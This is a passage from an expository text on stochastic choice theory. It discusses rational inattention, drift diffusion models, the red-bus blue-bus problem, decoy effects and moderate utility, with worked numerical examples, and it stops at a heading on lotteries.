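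The weights also change with the menu. When λ is 1.5, the person always takes the safe option. If we add a third option that pays 3 in the bad state and −3 in the good one, finding out the state becomes worthwhile. The person then takes the new option 91% of the time in the bad state and the risky option 91% of the time in the good state, and never takes the safe option. Adding the third option has raised the probability of the risky option from zero, which cannot happen in a random utility model and violates Luce's axiom.

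The weights stay fixed, however, as long as the prior, the menu and λ do, and Matějka and McKay show how to infer them from choices. Suppose that in some states two options both lead to a mug, although the person doesn't know this beforehand. Their payoffs are then equal, so the odds between them are P0(a)/P0(b). If the person chooses a 60% of the time in those states, and 80% of the time when a leads to a mug and b to a pen, the log-odds differ by 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98, which is the payoff gap between mug and pen in units of λ. An experimenter who controls what each option leads to can therefore remove the bias without asking anyone to choose in zero seconds.

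### Deadlines as prices and as limits

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues read λ(t) as the payoff a person gives up per unit of information, which the deadline determines. A deadline could equally limit how much information a person can take in, with no payoff given up for information within that limit. Sims used this version in 2003. Matějka and McKay note that the same formula then holds within any one choice problem, with λ replaced by the payoff gained per unit of extra capacity, but that the two versions differ when the problem changes.

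They differ in whether u can measure strength of preference. In the yoghurt example, a shopper whose capacity is 0.19 takes the better yoghurt 80% of the time whether it is better by 1 or by 1,000, since she uses all her capacity in both cases. Her implied λ is proportional to the payoff gap, so her log-odds don't depend on the gap's size. For u to measure strength of preference across separate choices, the person must be able to look more carefully when more is at stake. An experimenter could test whether people do this by raising the prizes while keeping the time limit the same.

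### Other costs of information

Matějka and McKay say that their results depend crucially on measuring information by entropy. *Discrete choice and rational inattention* (2020), by Fosgerau and colleagues, replaces the entropy cost with a broader class called Bregman information. It proves that, for one given prior, the choice probabilities can take the form of any random utility model with additive errors, such as the nested logit. Costly attention by itself therefore doesn't imply the softmax curve, and an analyst who accepts the theory but not the entropy cost still has to assume the curve for convenience, the practice that Cavagnaro and Regenwetter complain about.

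There is still little evidence on which information cost is right. Wang (2026), in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, summarises laboratory experiments by Dean and Neligh in which participants chose broadly as if they acquired information optimally, under some cost that the theory does not specify. Dean and Neligh also estimated several particular costs, including one based on a generalised entropy. Wang adds that Caplin and colleagues have found restrictions that would distinguish the entropy cost from others. These restrictions concern how learning changes when the prior changes or when the same uncertainty is described differently.

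Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, separates two things that a person may have to learn. A buyer of health insurance may not know what each plan covers, and may not know which illnesses to expect. In Engh's model the weight on an option is

φ(a)^η × P0(a)^(1−η) × exp(u(a)/λ).

The exposure φ(a) is how often the buyer runs into the option before looking for anything in particular, for instance because of where it sits on a shelf or website. The parameter η, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the cost comes from identifying the options. At η = 0, only the circumstances are costly to learn, and the model is Matějka and McKay's. At η = 1, only the options are costly to identify, the weights are fixed at φ, and α(a) = ln φ(a) doesn't change with λ. This α(a) is the constant bias of a softmax process, which can naturally be interpreted as a measure of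 exposure.

Engh's test uses the arrival of a new product that leaves the relative exposure of two older ones unchanged. If the older products' average odds go from 1 to 2, their odds within any one state should be multiplied by 2^(1−η). The constant bias is right if the odds within a state don't change (η = 1) and wrong if they double (η = 0). The same η must hold for every state, every pair of older products and every new arrival, so the data can contradict the model.

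### What people know before they look

Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, ask what an analyst can learn when people already know part of each payoff, such as the price, and still have to discover the rest. The known part works differently from the unknown part.

Suppose λ = 0.5 and two yoghurts differ in taste by ½, with each equally likely to be the tastier. At equal prices the shopper takes the tastier one 73% of the time. She then sees that yoghurt a is cheaper, by an amount worth 0.1 to her. She now takes a 88% of the time if it is the tastier and 50% of the time if it isn't. In both cases the log-odds for a have risen by 1.01. Of that rise, 0.2 is the saving divided by λ. The rest comes from the weights, because she now leans towards a before learning anything about the yoghurts' tastes. An analyst who attributed the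 whole change to u would value the saving at 0.51, about five times its true value.

If the saving is worth more than 0.22, she takes option a every time without looking. Kristensen and Zhu prove that with two options, the range of known payoffs in which a person considers both narrows as λ rises. With three or more options they find no such simple pattern, and the average probability of choosing an option can rise or fall with λ.

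This complicates the division of a yoghurt's features into those people see at a glance, which go into α, and the rest, which go into u. In the example, the price moves the log-odds by 1.01 at λ = 0.5 and by 0.71 at λ = 0.25. The two numbers would be equal if price belonged to α, and the second would be double the first if price belonged to u in the ordinary way.

Taste, which the shopper has to discover, behaves as the softmax formula requires. Her log-odds of choosing a are 2 higher when a is tastier than when b is tastier, and the difference in taste between a and b changes by 1 between these two states, so λ is 1/2. Kristensen and Zhu give a general formula for this calculation. It works even if the person's prior is wrong, because a mistaken prior changes the weights but not the effect of the discovered payoff. The analyst must, however, know the change in payoff in some unit.

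Wang applies a model of this kind to data on Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who can see the pay for a small job but not its difficulty when they decide whether to take it. Estimated information costs were close to zero for adverts that specified both the type and the amount of work. In the model, halving the cost of information would raise the average share of workers who take a job from 2.6% to 8.9%, and full information would raise it to 12.9%. The elasticity with respect to pay would fall from 0.287 to 0.068 with the cost halved and to 0.037 with full information. Lowering the cost of information shrinks the exaggerated effect of the yoghurt's visible price in the same way. The figures for workers are model predictions, which nobody has tested by lowering the workers' information costs.

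An analyst can't tell which model to trust from fit alone, because a logit that fits well can still give the wrong payoffs. *Estimation of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models* (Zhu, 2026) compared the approach with an ordinary logit, which assumes that people know every payoff, in an experiment calibrated to data on travel choices. The two models fitted the choices about equally well, but the ordinary logit was less accurate about how much travellers cared about uncertain travel time and how they would respond to faster journeys.

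### Accumulating evidence until a threshold

Rational inattention explains what a person would gain by choosing according to the formula, but not how they do it. The drift diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978, describes a mechanism for choosing between two options. Evidence for each option arrives in a noisy stream, at an average rate r(a) for option a. Neuroscientists connect this rate with the firing rate of a group of neurons that represents the value of a, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call it the neural utility.

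The person tracks the difference Z between the evidence for a and the evidence for b. After τ seconds, Z is normally distributed with mean δτ, where δ = r(a) − r(b), and variance 2τ. The person takes a as soon as Z reaches a threshold β, or b as soon as it reaches −β. A higher threshold makes the comparison slower and more accurate.

The choice probability follows from a short argument. At any fixed moment the average of exp(−δZ) is exactly 1, because the drift lowers it by a factor exp(−δ²τ) and the noise raises it by exp(δ²τ). The average is still 1 when the comparison ends. At that point Z is β with some probability P and −β otherwise, so

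P exp(−δβ) + (1 − P) exp(δβ) = 1.

Solving for P gives 1/(1 + exp(−δβ)), the logit formula for two options. The log-odds are β(r(a) − r(b)), so the threshold β corresponds to 1/λ.

The model also predicts how long a comparison takes. On average, Z ends at β(2P − 1) and moves at speed δ, so the average duration is β(2P − 1)/δ. At the threshold of 0.849 that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use for a four-second limit, a comparison picks the better option 70% of the time and takes 0.34 seconds on average when the gap is 1, compared with 99.7% and 0.12 seconds when the gap is 7.

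### From pairs to larger menus

To extend this mechanism to larger menus, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues combine it with a search procedure that physicists led by Nicholas Metropolis introduced in 1953. They call the result the Metropolis-DDM algorithm. A person with t seconds to choose from a menu proceeds as follows:

1. Set a threshold β(t) suited to the time limit.
2. Pick an option at random as the provisional choice.
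3. Pick a rival for it. Pairs that take less time to compare come up more often, in inverse proportion to the expected duration of the comparison.
4. Compare the two by accumulating evidence, and keep the winner as the provisional choice.
5. Go back to step 3, and when the time runs out, take the current provisional choice. A comparison still in progress doesn't count.

Losers stay in the menu and can come up again. That makes sense because a noisy comparison may have eliminated the wrong option.

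The algorithm leads to the softmax formula because switches balance out. In the long run, people following it switch from b to a as often as from a to b. The proposal rule is symmetric, meaning that a comes up against b as often as b against a, so the balance depends only on how often each is the provisional choice and how often it then loses. In the unbiased running example with β = 1, b is the provisional choice 24.5% of the time and loses to a 73.1% of the time. The product is 17.9%. Option a is the provisional choice 66.5% of the time and loses to b 26.9% of the time, which is 17.9% again. For any pair, balance requires the ratio of the two shares to equal the odds from a single comparison, exp(β(r(a) − r(b))), and the shares are therefore

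m(a) = exp(β(t)r(a)) / Σ_b exp(β(t)r(b)).

Theorem 5 in Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' article states that the choices approach these shares from any starting point, and that the remaining distance shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons. The average number of comparisons is at least 2t/β² − 1. The formula holds at the deadline only if this number is large enough, and it isn't obvious that it is for choices that take a few seconds.

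They therefore simulated 10,000 choices from a menu of eight snacks in each of four conditions. One menu had values evenly spaced from −3.5 to 3.5, and the other had four pairs of equally good snacks, with values of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5.

| Menu | Time limit | Threshold | Average comparisons | Share of the best value under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 4 s | 0.849 | 18 | 57% |
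| Four equal pairs | 4 s | 0.849 | 12 | 59% |
| All different | 12 s | 1.442 | 32 | 76% |
| Four equal pairs | 12 s | 1.442 | 19 | 77% |

In every condition, the simulated choice shares looked the same as the formula's on a plot. A mechanism with realistic thresholds can therefore produce the formula within four seconds, which had been in doubt.

The simulated person is less realistic in two ways. They make eighteen comparisons in four seconds, or 0.22 seconds each, and they spend no time moving their eyes from one snack to the next. Someone with time for only one comparison between two random snacks would choose the best of eight at most a quarter of the time, whereas the formula predicts 57%. The formula therefore holds only if people compare quickly or have a fair amount of time.

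The algorithm also discards evidence. When the simulated person is offered two snacks with a gap of 1 for four seconds, they compare them about a dozen times, start from zero each time, and choose the better one 70% of the time. A person who added up all the evidence over the four seconds would choose the better one 92% of the time. With two options, that person's choices would also follow a probit curve instead of a logit. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues motivate the procedure by the limits of working memory, but one running total is not much to remember.

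### A head start for one option

If initial bias gives one option a head start, so that Z no longer starts at zero, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that the algorithm leads to

m(a) = exp(β(t)r(a) + ς(a)) / Σ_b exp(β(t)r(b) + ς(b)),

which is the softmax formula with ς as the bias, provided that two conditions hold. The bias must be the same at every deadline. The comparisons must also be transitive, in the sense that noise alone produces any cycles: the person goes from a to b to c and back to a as often as the other way round. If starting points favoured a over b, b over c and c over a, the person would tend to go round in one direction, and the long-run shares would not have the softmax form.

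The first condition does not require a fixed starting point. In the running example, c has three times the initial weight of a and b, and the following head start produces this bias.

| Threshold (1/λ) | Head start of c against a | Head start of c against b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

The head start has to grow with the threshold. It also has to be larger against b than against a, although the initial bias is the same in both cases and a and b differ only in payoff. The person would need to set the starting point according to a payoff gap they have yet to discover. At low thresholds the difference in head starts is negligible, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' account of α as a starting point is a good approximation. Under generous deadlines it is hard to see how the mechanism would produce the right head starts by itself.

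### Checking the payoff against something else

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues propose matching the quantities in the mechanism with the quantities in the formula:

| Estimated from comparisons of pairs | Estimated from choice frequencies |
|---|---|
| Rate of evidence r | Payoff u |
| Threshold β | Inverse of noise, 1/λ |
| Starting-point bias ς | Initial bias α |

An analyst would estimate u and λ from choices among many options at several deadlines, and would separately estimate r and β from choices between two options and their response times. If people follow the algorithm, r should equal ku + h for some constants k > 0 and h, and β should equal 1/(kλ).

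Response times make it possible to check this. Choice frequencies alone give only the product βδ, which is the log-odds. Combined with the log-odds, the average duration also gives β/δ, which separates β from δ. With log-odds of 0.849 and an average of 0.34 seconds, β is 0.849 and δ is 1. If the payoff were only a by-product of fitting choice frequencies, there would be no reason to expect it to predict how fast people answer. If it does predict this, it describes something that also governs the comparison itself.

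Agreement would still not show whether r measures strength of preference or only how easily a person can tell two options apart. Rational inattention can explain why the two would be related, since people look harder when the stakes are higher, but the simple diffusion model treats the rate as fixed and so cannot represent this response.

Webb and colleagues cite reviews of more than 200 data sets in which activity in two brain regions, the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, closely follows the values that economists estimate by other methods. Some signal like r therefore seems to exist. But errors in the scanner data pull the estimated link between activity and choice towards zero, and in Webb and colleagues' own analysis the brain data predicted choices barely as well as the goods' prices and quality ratings. Such measurements are far too rough to show whether one gap in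 value is twice another.

Most tests of the mechanism on real choices have used pairs of options. The more elaborate version that fitted the food choices in Milosavljevic and colleagues' study no longer gives exactly logistic frequencies. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues expect the algorithm to still settle into stable shares with richer diffusion models, though probably without a simple formula.

Eye-tracking studies since 1975 have supported the idea that people choosing from larger menus compare options in pairs. Most models of choice among several options instead assume that evidence for all of them builds up at once. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues say that whether paired comparisons underlie such choices is an open challenge. Their simulations suggest that, with the same time limit, people should make about 50% more comparisons when eight snacks differ widely in value than when they come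 in equally good pairs. An eye tracker could test this by counting the comparisons.

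## Similar options and hard comparisons

The softmax formula describes each option by a payoff and a bias, and does not include how similar two options are. This causes problems when a menu contains near copies, and when some pairs of options are much easier to compare than others.

### The red bus and the blue bus

Gerard Debreu raised the first difficulty in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. Matějka and McKay recount it in the form economists now call the red-bus blue-bus problem. A commuter can go to work by train or by red bus, and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs from the red one only in colour. She doesn't care about colour, so she would choose each option half the time if offered any two of the three.

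Suppose a traveller is equally likely to choose either option in any pair drawn from a train and two buses that differ only in colour. Under Luce's axioms, the three options then have equal weights, so she takes each a third of the time. Adding the second bus cuts the train's share from 50% to 33%, and buses in nine colours would cut it to 10%. Debreu found this counter-intuitive. We would expect her to still take the train half the time and each of the two buses a quarter of the time.

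An initial bias toward the train doesn't fix this. Raising α for the train by ln 2 (about 0.69) gives shares of one half, one quarter and one quarter in the menu of three. But the same bias applies in every menu, so she would take the train two thirds of the time when the choice is only between the train and the red bus. Longer deadlines lower the noise, but they don't help either, because the three payoffs are equal and without the bias her shares stay at one third at any noise level.

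The estimated payoffs also depend on the menu. If real commuters split 50, 25 and 25 between the train and the two buses, a multinomial logit fitted to all three options puts the train's payoff 0.69 units of noise above that of either bus. Fitted to choices between pairs, the same model gives all three options equal payoffs.

Rational inattention avoids the problem because its weights P0(a), the average probabilities of choosing each option, depend on the menu. Matějka and McKay call two options duplicates if the person knows beforehand that their payoffs are equal, even if she doesn't know what the payoffs are. They prove that adding a duplicate leaves the probability of every other option unchanged, while the duplicates share the original's probability. In the example, P0 is one half for the train, and the two buses' weights sum to one half. The theory doesn't determine how she divides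 her bus trips between the colours, since she gains nothing by preferring one.

The theory also covers options that are similar but not identical. In another example, the train is worth ½ for certain and each bus is worth 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow, with even chances. If the two buses always run at the same speed, the commuter takes a bus half the time. If their speeds are unrelated and information costs 0.4 per unit, she takes a bus 85% of the time, compared with 75% if information were free. If one bus is very likely to be fast when the other is slow, she never takes the train, even though both buses are sometimes slow at once.

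### Letting the errors go together

Econometricians usually deal with similar options by keeping random utility and dropping the assumption of independent errors. If whatever makes the red bus attractive this morning also makes the blue bus attractive, adding the blue bus does little to raise the chance that a commuter chooses a bus over the train.

The nested logit, which McFadden introduced in 1978, groups the options into nests. Errors within a nest can be correlated, and a parameter θ between 0 and 1 measures how independent they are. At θ = 1 the model is the multinomial logit. If the two buses share a nest, the train is in its own, and all three payoffs are equal, the train's share is 1/(1 + 2^θ), which rises to one half as θ falls to zero.

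The correlated probit uses normal errors with any pattern of correlation. The mixed logit lets payoffs vary between people or occasions, and each choice follows the multinomial logit given those payoffs. For the mixed logit in the table, half the commuters prefer either bus to the train by the amount shown, in units of noise, and the other half prefer the train by the same amount. In every row, commuters would split evenly between the train and one bus if those were the only options.

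| Model | Setting | Train | Each bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | none | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Nested logit | θ = 0.5 | 41.4% | 29.3% |
| Nested logit | θ = 0.1 | 48.3% | 25.9% |
| Correlated probit | correlation 0.5 | 38.5% | 30.8% |
| Correlated probit | correlation 0.9 | 44.9% | 27.5% |
| Mixed logit | preference of 2 | 42.5% | 28.7% |
| Mixed logit | preference of 5 | 49.5% | 25.2% |

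The payoff means something slightly different in each model. In the nested logit, u(a) is still the average value of option a, but the log-odds between two options in the same nest are their payoff gap divided by both θ and the noise. Log-odds of 1 therefore correspond to a smaller payoff gap between two buses than between a bus and the train.

An analyst can estimate θ by comparing each bus with the train. Suppose a commuter chooses the red bus over the train 62% of the time (log-odds of 0.5) and the blue bus over the train half the time (log-odds of 0). The red bus's payoff is then 0.5 higher than the blue bus's. If she chooses the red bus over the blue bus 73% of the time (log-odds of 1), θ must be 0.5, the ratio of the payoff difference to the log-odds. A multinomial logit would have predicted that she chooses the red bus over the blue bus 62% of the time.

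In the probit, u(a) is again an average value. The frequency of choosing a over b depends on the payoff gap divided by the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. When the errors of the two buses have a correlation of 0.9, this standard deviation is about a third of what it would be for independent errors. A payoff gap between the buses therefore has the same effect on choice frequency as a gap about three times as large between a bus and the train.

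In the mixed logit, each person has an ordinary softmax payoff, and only the group's choices depart from Luce's axioms. In the table, a bus and the train have the same average payoff, but no commuter is indifferent between them. The mixed logit does not fully solve Debreu's problem for individuals, because a second bus still makes each commuter more likely to take a bus. The probability rises from 88% to 94% for a commuter whose payoff is 2 higher for a bus than for the train, and from 12% to 21% for one with the opposite preference.

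### When an added option helps another

Correlated errors let a new option take more choice probability from its closest rivals, but they can't let it make a rival more likely to be chosen than before. That would violate Regularity, which every random utility model satisfies whatever the shape or correlation of its errors. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* points out that choices that violate Regularity always violate the constant odds of Luce's axiom too, but that the odds can change without violating Regularity, as they do with the buses.

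In 1977 Luce wrote that Regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had refuted. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, refuted it with 153 business students, who chose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, films and television sets. In one choice, a six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, and another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Some students also saw a third beer, a decoy at $1.80 with a rating of 40. The first beer, called the target, dominates the decoy, but the second, called the competitor, doesn't because it costs more.

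Students chose the decoys only 2% of the time, but adding a decoy raised one car's share from 44% to 66%. Across products and decoy positions, the target's share was higher with the decoy than without it in 18 of 24 cases, by 9.2 percentage points on average. Marketing researchers call this the attraction effect. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the targets' share fell only from 56% to 53%. Huber and colleagues suspected that students were repeating their first choices.

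A long dispute followed over how general the attraction effect is. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Frederick, Lee and Baskin object that shoppers choose a television by walking around the store and looking at the sets, not by comparing pairs of numbers for price and picture quality. They knew of only five earlier studies that had found the effect with less stylised options, and they could not replicate any of them.

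Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, tested the effect on 2,293 participants, using an analysis plan fixed in advance. They described six consumer goods with numbers or bar graphs, in two layouts and six orders, which made 24 formats. Participants chose the target significantly more often than the competitor in 23 of them. The target received about 60% of the choices that went to either, or 1.5 times as many as the competitor. The effect was stronger with numbers (62%) than with graphs (58%). It was strongest when the options ran decoy, target, competitor (66%), and weakest when the competitor stood between the other two.

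Hasan and colleagues measured the relative share of the target, which can rise without violating Regularity if the decoy mostly takes choices from the competitor. But participants chose the decoy about 6% of the time, which leaves the target with about 57% of all choices. Each of the two main options took a turn as the target, so without a decoy the target's share must average exactly 50%. Under Regularity, adding a decoy could not raise that average. The results therefore violate Regularity, at least for goods described by two numbers or two bars. The experiment doesn't address the objection about televisions that people can look at.

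Evidence from shops suggests a much smaller effect. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million wine purchases at a British grocery chain. They looked at pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and the other better rated, that customers bought about equally often. When the cheaper wine beat the average of the other wines on both price and rating, its share of the pair rose from 50% to about 52%. When the better-rated wine did so, its share rose by about one percentage point. The shift was much weaker among customers who bought wine often.

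Devine and colleagues had to infer which wines were on the shelf from what customers bought in the same shop on the same day. Shops also don't stock wines at random. A shop whose customers like cheap wine may stock a different range, so local tastes could explain some of the shift. They also cite a large field experiment on a flight-booking website that found no attraction effect.

Where it occurs, the decoy effect is a problem for u that no choice of error distribution can fix. Two beers have equal payoffs if they get equal shares when only those two are offered. If adding a decoy shifts the split between them to 60 to 40, the payoff gap becomes 0.41 units of noise. A decoy for the other beer reverses the sign, so the payoff depends on the menu as well as the beer.

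A model can produce such a reversal by assuming that people judge options by their rank. Huber and colleagues already suggested that people might hold a sort of tournament and count wins. Without the decoy, each beer wins once, one on price and the other on quality. Another decoy they used, at $2.20 with a quality of 50, would bring each beer to two wins, because the target beats it on price and ties with it on quality, while the competitor beats it on quality. If ties don't count, the decoy has to be worse than the target on both attributes to put the target ahead. With a decoy at $2.20 and a quality of 40, the target would have three wins and the competitor two. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) builds a full model on ranks, in which a decoy changes the ranks of both original options and can reverse their choice ranking even though people pay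 attention to the same attributes throughout.

### Paris, Rome and one dollar

Similarity also matters when there are only two options. A traveller choosing between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome takes each half the time. Offered the Paris trip or the same trip plus one dollar, she takes the dollar 99% of the time. How often will she choose Paris plus a dollar over Rome?

Under Luce's axioms, log-odds add up. They are 4.6 for Paris plus a dollar against Paris and 0 for Paris against Rome, so they are 4.6 for Paris plus a dollar against Rome. The traveller who couldn't decide between the two cities would then choose Paris plus a dollar over Rome 99% of the time, but most people would expect her to hesitate almost as much as before.

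*Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, traces the example to the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen in 1958. Savage's story of the boy, the pony and the two bicycles makes the same point, and Amos Tversky recast it as a choice of holidays in 1972.

The example contradicts the claim that a choice is easier when the absolute difference in utility is larger. Paris and Rome have the same utility, since she takes each half the time. Paris plus a dollar is therefore equally far above both, so the two choices should be equally easy. But choosing between Paris plus a dollar and Paris is trivial, while choosing between Paris plus a dollar and Rome is hard. Replacing the logistic curve with another curve doesn't remove the contradiction, because any curve gives equal utility differences equal choice frequencies. Adding initial bias doesn't remove it either, because payoff and bias combine into one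 Luce value for each option, and the same argument applies to Luce values.

The traveller is imagined, but Tversky and Edward Russo tested the idea in 1969 with a task that has right answers. As He and Natenzon describe it, prison inmates in Michigan saw pairs of rectangles and tried to pick the larger one. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against a rectangle of similar shape and 67% of the time against one of a very different shape. The difference in area was the same in both cases, but an analyst who read utility from log-odds would infer a difference in utility 2.4 times as large in the first.

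He and Natenzon give two more cases. Soltani, De Martino and Camerer adjusted a safe and a risky gamble so that each of 21 students was about indifferent between them, then offered the students choices between gambles. Lea and Ryan recorded which of three males' calls female túngara frogs preferred. Each row of the table gives the frequencies of choosing a over b, b over c and a over c.

| Choosers | a over b | b over c | a over c | a over c under softmax |
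|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inmates, rectangles | 85% | 50% | 67% | 85% |
| Students, gambles | 95% | 50% | 78% | 95% |
| Frogs, calls | 63% | 84% | 69% | 90% |

All three rows violate strong stochastic transitivity, which Davidson and Marschak set out to test. It requires the last frequency to be at least as high as the larger of the other two. Tversky and Russo proved that this property holds exactly when the choice frequency is a function of one number for a and one for b, rising with the first and falling with the second. So no scale that gives each rectangle a single number can account for the inmates' choices, whichever such function turns the numbers into frequencies.

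### Dividing the gap by a distance

The models that do fit such data add a second quantity, which belongs to the pair and measures how different its two options are. In the moderate utility model, which Henry Halff proposed in 1976, the frequency of choosing a over b is

p(a,b) = F((u(a) − u(b))/d(a,b)),

where F is an increasing function that treats the two options symmetrically. The number d(a,b) is a distance. It is positive for different options, the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality, so that d(a,c) is never larger than d(a,b) + d(b,c). In a softmax process, the noise λ(t) is the same for every pair. Here each pair has its own.

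Suppose F is logistic and the traveller takes Paris plus a dollar over Rome 51% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.04. The model fits if Paris plus a dollar is about 115 times as far from Rome as from Paris. The triangle inequality then requires the distance between Paris and Rome to be between 114 and 116 times the distance between the two Paris trips.

Several familiar models have this form for choices between two options. In the nested logit, the distance is θ within a nest and 1 between nests. In the correlated probit, it is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. In Tversky's elimination by aspects, an option's value is the total weight of its features, the distance between two options is the total weight of the features they don't share, and p(a,b) is one half plus half the ratio of the difference in value to the distance. If Paris and Rome each have unshared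 features with a weight of 1,000 and a dollar weighs 1, the traveller chooses Paris plus a dollar over Paris 100% of the time, because the dollar is the only difference. She chooses it over Rome 50.02% of the time.

He and Natenzon prove that the model's only testable implication is moderate transitivity. If a beats b and b beats c, each at least half the time, then a must beat c more often than the smaller of those two frequencies, unless all three frequencies are equal. For example, if a beats b 60% of the time and b beats c 80% of the time, a must beat c more than 60% of the time. Strong transitivity would require more than 80%, and weak transitivity only more than 50%.

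A numerical example shows why the model implies this. Suppose u falls by 4 from a to b, over a distance of 2, and by 3 from b to c, over a distance of 3. The ratios of fall to distance are 2 and 1. From a to c, u falls by 7 and the distance is at most 5, so the ratio is at least 1.4, above the smaller of the other two. He and Natenzon also prove the converse, that for any moderately transitive frequencies on a finite set of options, some u, d and F reproduce them.

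The models for pairs form a series, in which each allows everything that the one above it allows and more.

| Model | p(a,b) is an increasing function of | What it requires of the frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | u(a) − u(b), with a logistic curve | A cycle of choices is equally likely in either direction |
| Fechnerian | u(a) − u(b) | They never imply contradictory orders of utility gaps |
| Simple scalability | u(a) and −u(b), combined in any way | Strong transitivity |
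| Moderate utility | (u(a) − u(b))/d(a,b) | Moderate transitivity |
| Weak utility | The same, without the triangle inequality | Weak transitivity |

The first three rows also assume that no option always wins. A psychometric utility belongs in the second row, so the inmates' judgments of the rectangles rule it out for those inmates.

The extra freedom in the fourth row is useful only if the model still rules out some patterns of choice. If three options are numbered so that each is chosen over those after it more than half the time, the three pairwise choice frequencies can be ranked in six different orders, assuming no two are equal. Strong transitivity allows two of these orders and moderate transitivity allows four. With five options, moderate transitivity allows fewer than one in 17 of the orders that weak transitivity allows. He and Natenzon cite a 1992 review by Mellers and colleagues,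 which found that choices often satisfy weak and moderate transitivity, with a few exceptions, and frequently violate strong transitivity. The choices in all three rows of the table of experiments satisfy moderate transitivity.

Even weak transitivity can fail when frequencies come from a group. If a third of people rank three films in the order a, b, c, another third b, c, a, and the rest c, a, b, then two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds b to c, and two thirds c to a. No u can represent the group's preferences, even though each person's ranking is transitive.

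Natenzon's 2019 model connects hard comparisons with the attraction effect. The chooser doesn't know what the options are worth and receives noisy signals about them, which become more precise over time. Signals about similar options have correlated errors, so the chooser quickly learns which of two similar options is better, while the comparison with a dissimilar one stays unclear. Learning that the target is better than a similar decoy raises the chooser's estimate of the target's value. If the chooser expects values to follow a normal distribution and knows only that the target is better than the decoy, the target's expected value is 0.56 standard deviations above average, while the dissimilar competitor's is still average.

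Each option in this model has one fixed utility in every menu, and the decoy affects only the chooser's beliefs about those utilities. With unlimited time, the chooser picks the best option whether or not the decoy is present. An experimenter could test this by adding decoys to choices made under several deadlines. The theorem by He and Natenzon covers only pairs, and they leave open how to extend moderate utility to larger menus.

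### What the payoff still measures

In a moderate utility model, we can still recover the utility ranking from choice probabilities. An unbiased chooser takes a over b at least half the time exactly when u(a) ≥ u(b), because dividing the utility gap by a distance doesn't change its sign. If the chooser has an initial bias, the sign of the weight of evidence gives the ranking instead, provided that the bias adds to the log-odds as in the softmax formula.

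It seems better to read the ratio of the gap to the distance as the ease of a choice than as the strength of a preference, because an easy choice can involve a weak preference. He and Natenzon suggest reading the ratio as strength, but then the traveller prefers Paris plus a dollar to Paris 115 times as strongly as she prefers it to Rome, which is odd when the difference is only a dollar. If the ratio measures ease, though, an analyst who observes only the ratio can't recover the gap. Log-odds of 1 could come from a gap of 1 over a distance of 1 or a gap of 10 over a distance of 10, and He and Natenzon note that choices from a finite set of options don't determine u, d and F uniquely.

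Comparing deadlines doesn't reveal the problem. Suppose the noise halves between two deadlines while the distances stay the same. The traveller's weight of evidence for Paris plus a dollar doubles, from 4.6 to 9.2 against Paris and from 0.04 to 0.08 against Rome. Every ratio between weights stays the same, so she passes every test of whether her payoffs are stable over time, even though she fails Luce's axioms at each deadline. An experimenter also has to check whether the log-odds of pairs add up.

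Where they do add up, this objection does not apply to the psychometric reading. If all pairs in a set of options are equally far apart, d is constant, the model becomes Fechnerian, and u has all three properties of a psychometric utility within the set. For example, the payoffs of the buses in one nest form their own scale, with a different unit from the one for comparisons between buses and trains.

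Equal distances are hard to reconcile with the connected sets of options that make u cardinally unique, because such sets contain both almost identical options and options that are far apart. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' theorem also requires choice frequencies to change continuously, so the split between two options must approach 50–50 as they become more alike. But a trip to Paris and the same trip plus one cent are very much alike, and a person who notices the cent will nearly always choose the trip that includes it.

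The analyst can avoid this difficulty by comparing every option with the same outside option, chosen to be about equally hard to compare with all of them. The recovery formulas already use a reference option z, and they give the right payoffs for a set of options if d(x,z) is the same for every x in the set. With Rome as the reference, one dollar raises the log-odds for Paris by 0.04. If each further dollar does the same, it takes 25 dollars to raise Paris from 50% to 73%, and the analyst can compare that sum with what it takes to sway the traveller towards a better hotel. With direct choices between Paris trips, the estimated payoff of the first dollar would have been 4.6 rather than 0.04.

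## Choices between lotteries

A lottery is an option whose outcome depends on chance, such as an even chance of 20 or 80 euros. Experimenters like lotteries because they can set every prize and probability exactly. Olschewski and colleagues report that people who face the same two lotteries twice make the same choice only about 75 to 85% of the time.

Economists usually describe these choices with expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived from axioms in the 1940s. Each prize x has a utility u(x), and a lottery's utility is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If u(x) = √x, 50 euros for certain has a utility of 7.07, and the even chance of 20 or 80 euros has a utility of 6.71. The gamble's certainty equivalent is 45 euros, the certain amount with the same utility. A person with this utility function is risk-averse, because 45 euros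 is less than the gamble's average payout of 50 euros.

This u is cardinally unique, like a psychometric utility. But it comes from which lottery a person prefers, and its curvature represents their attitude to risk. A psychometric utility comes from how often the person chooses each lottery, so the two could be different functions.

### When the two utilities coincide

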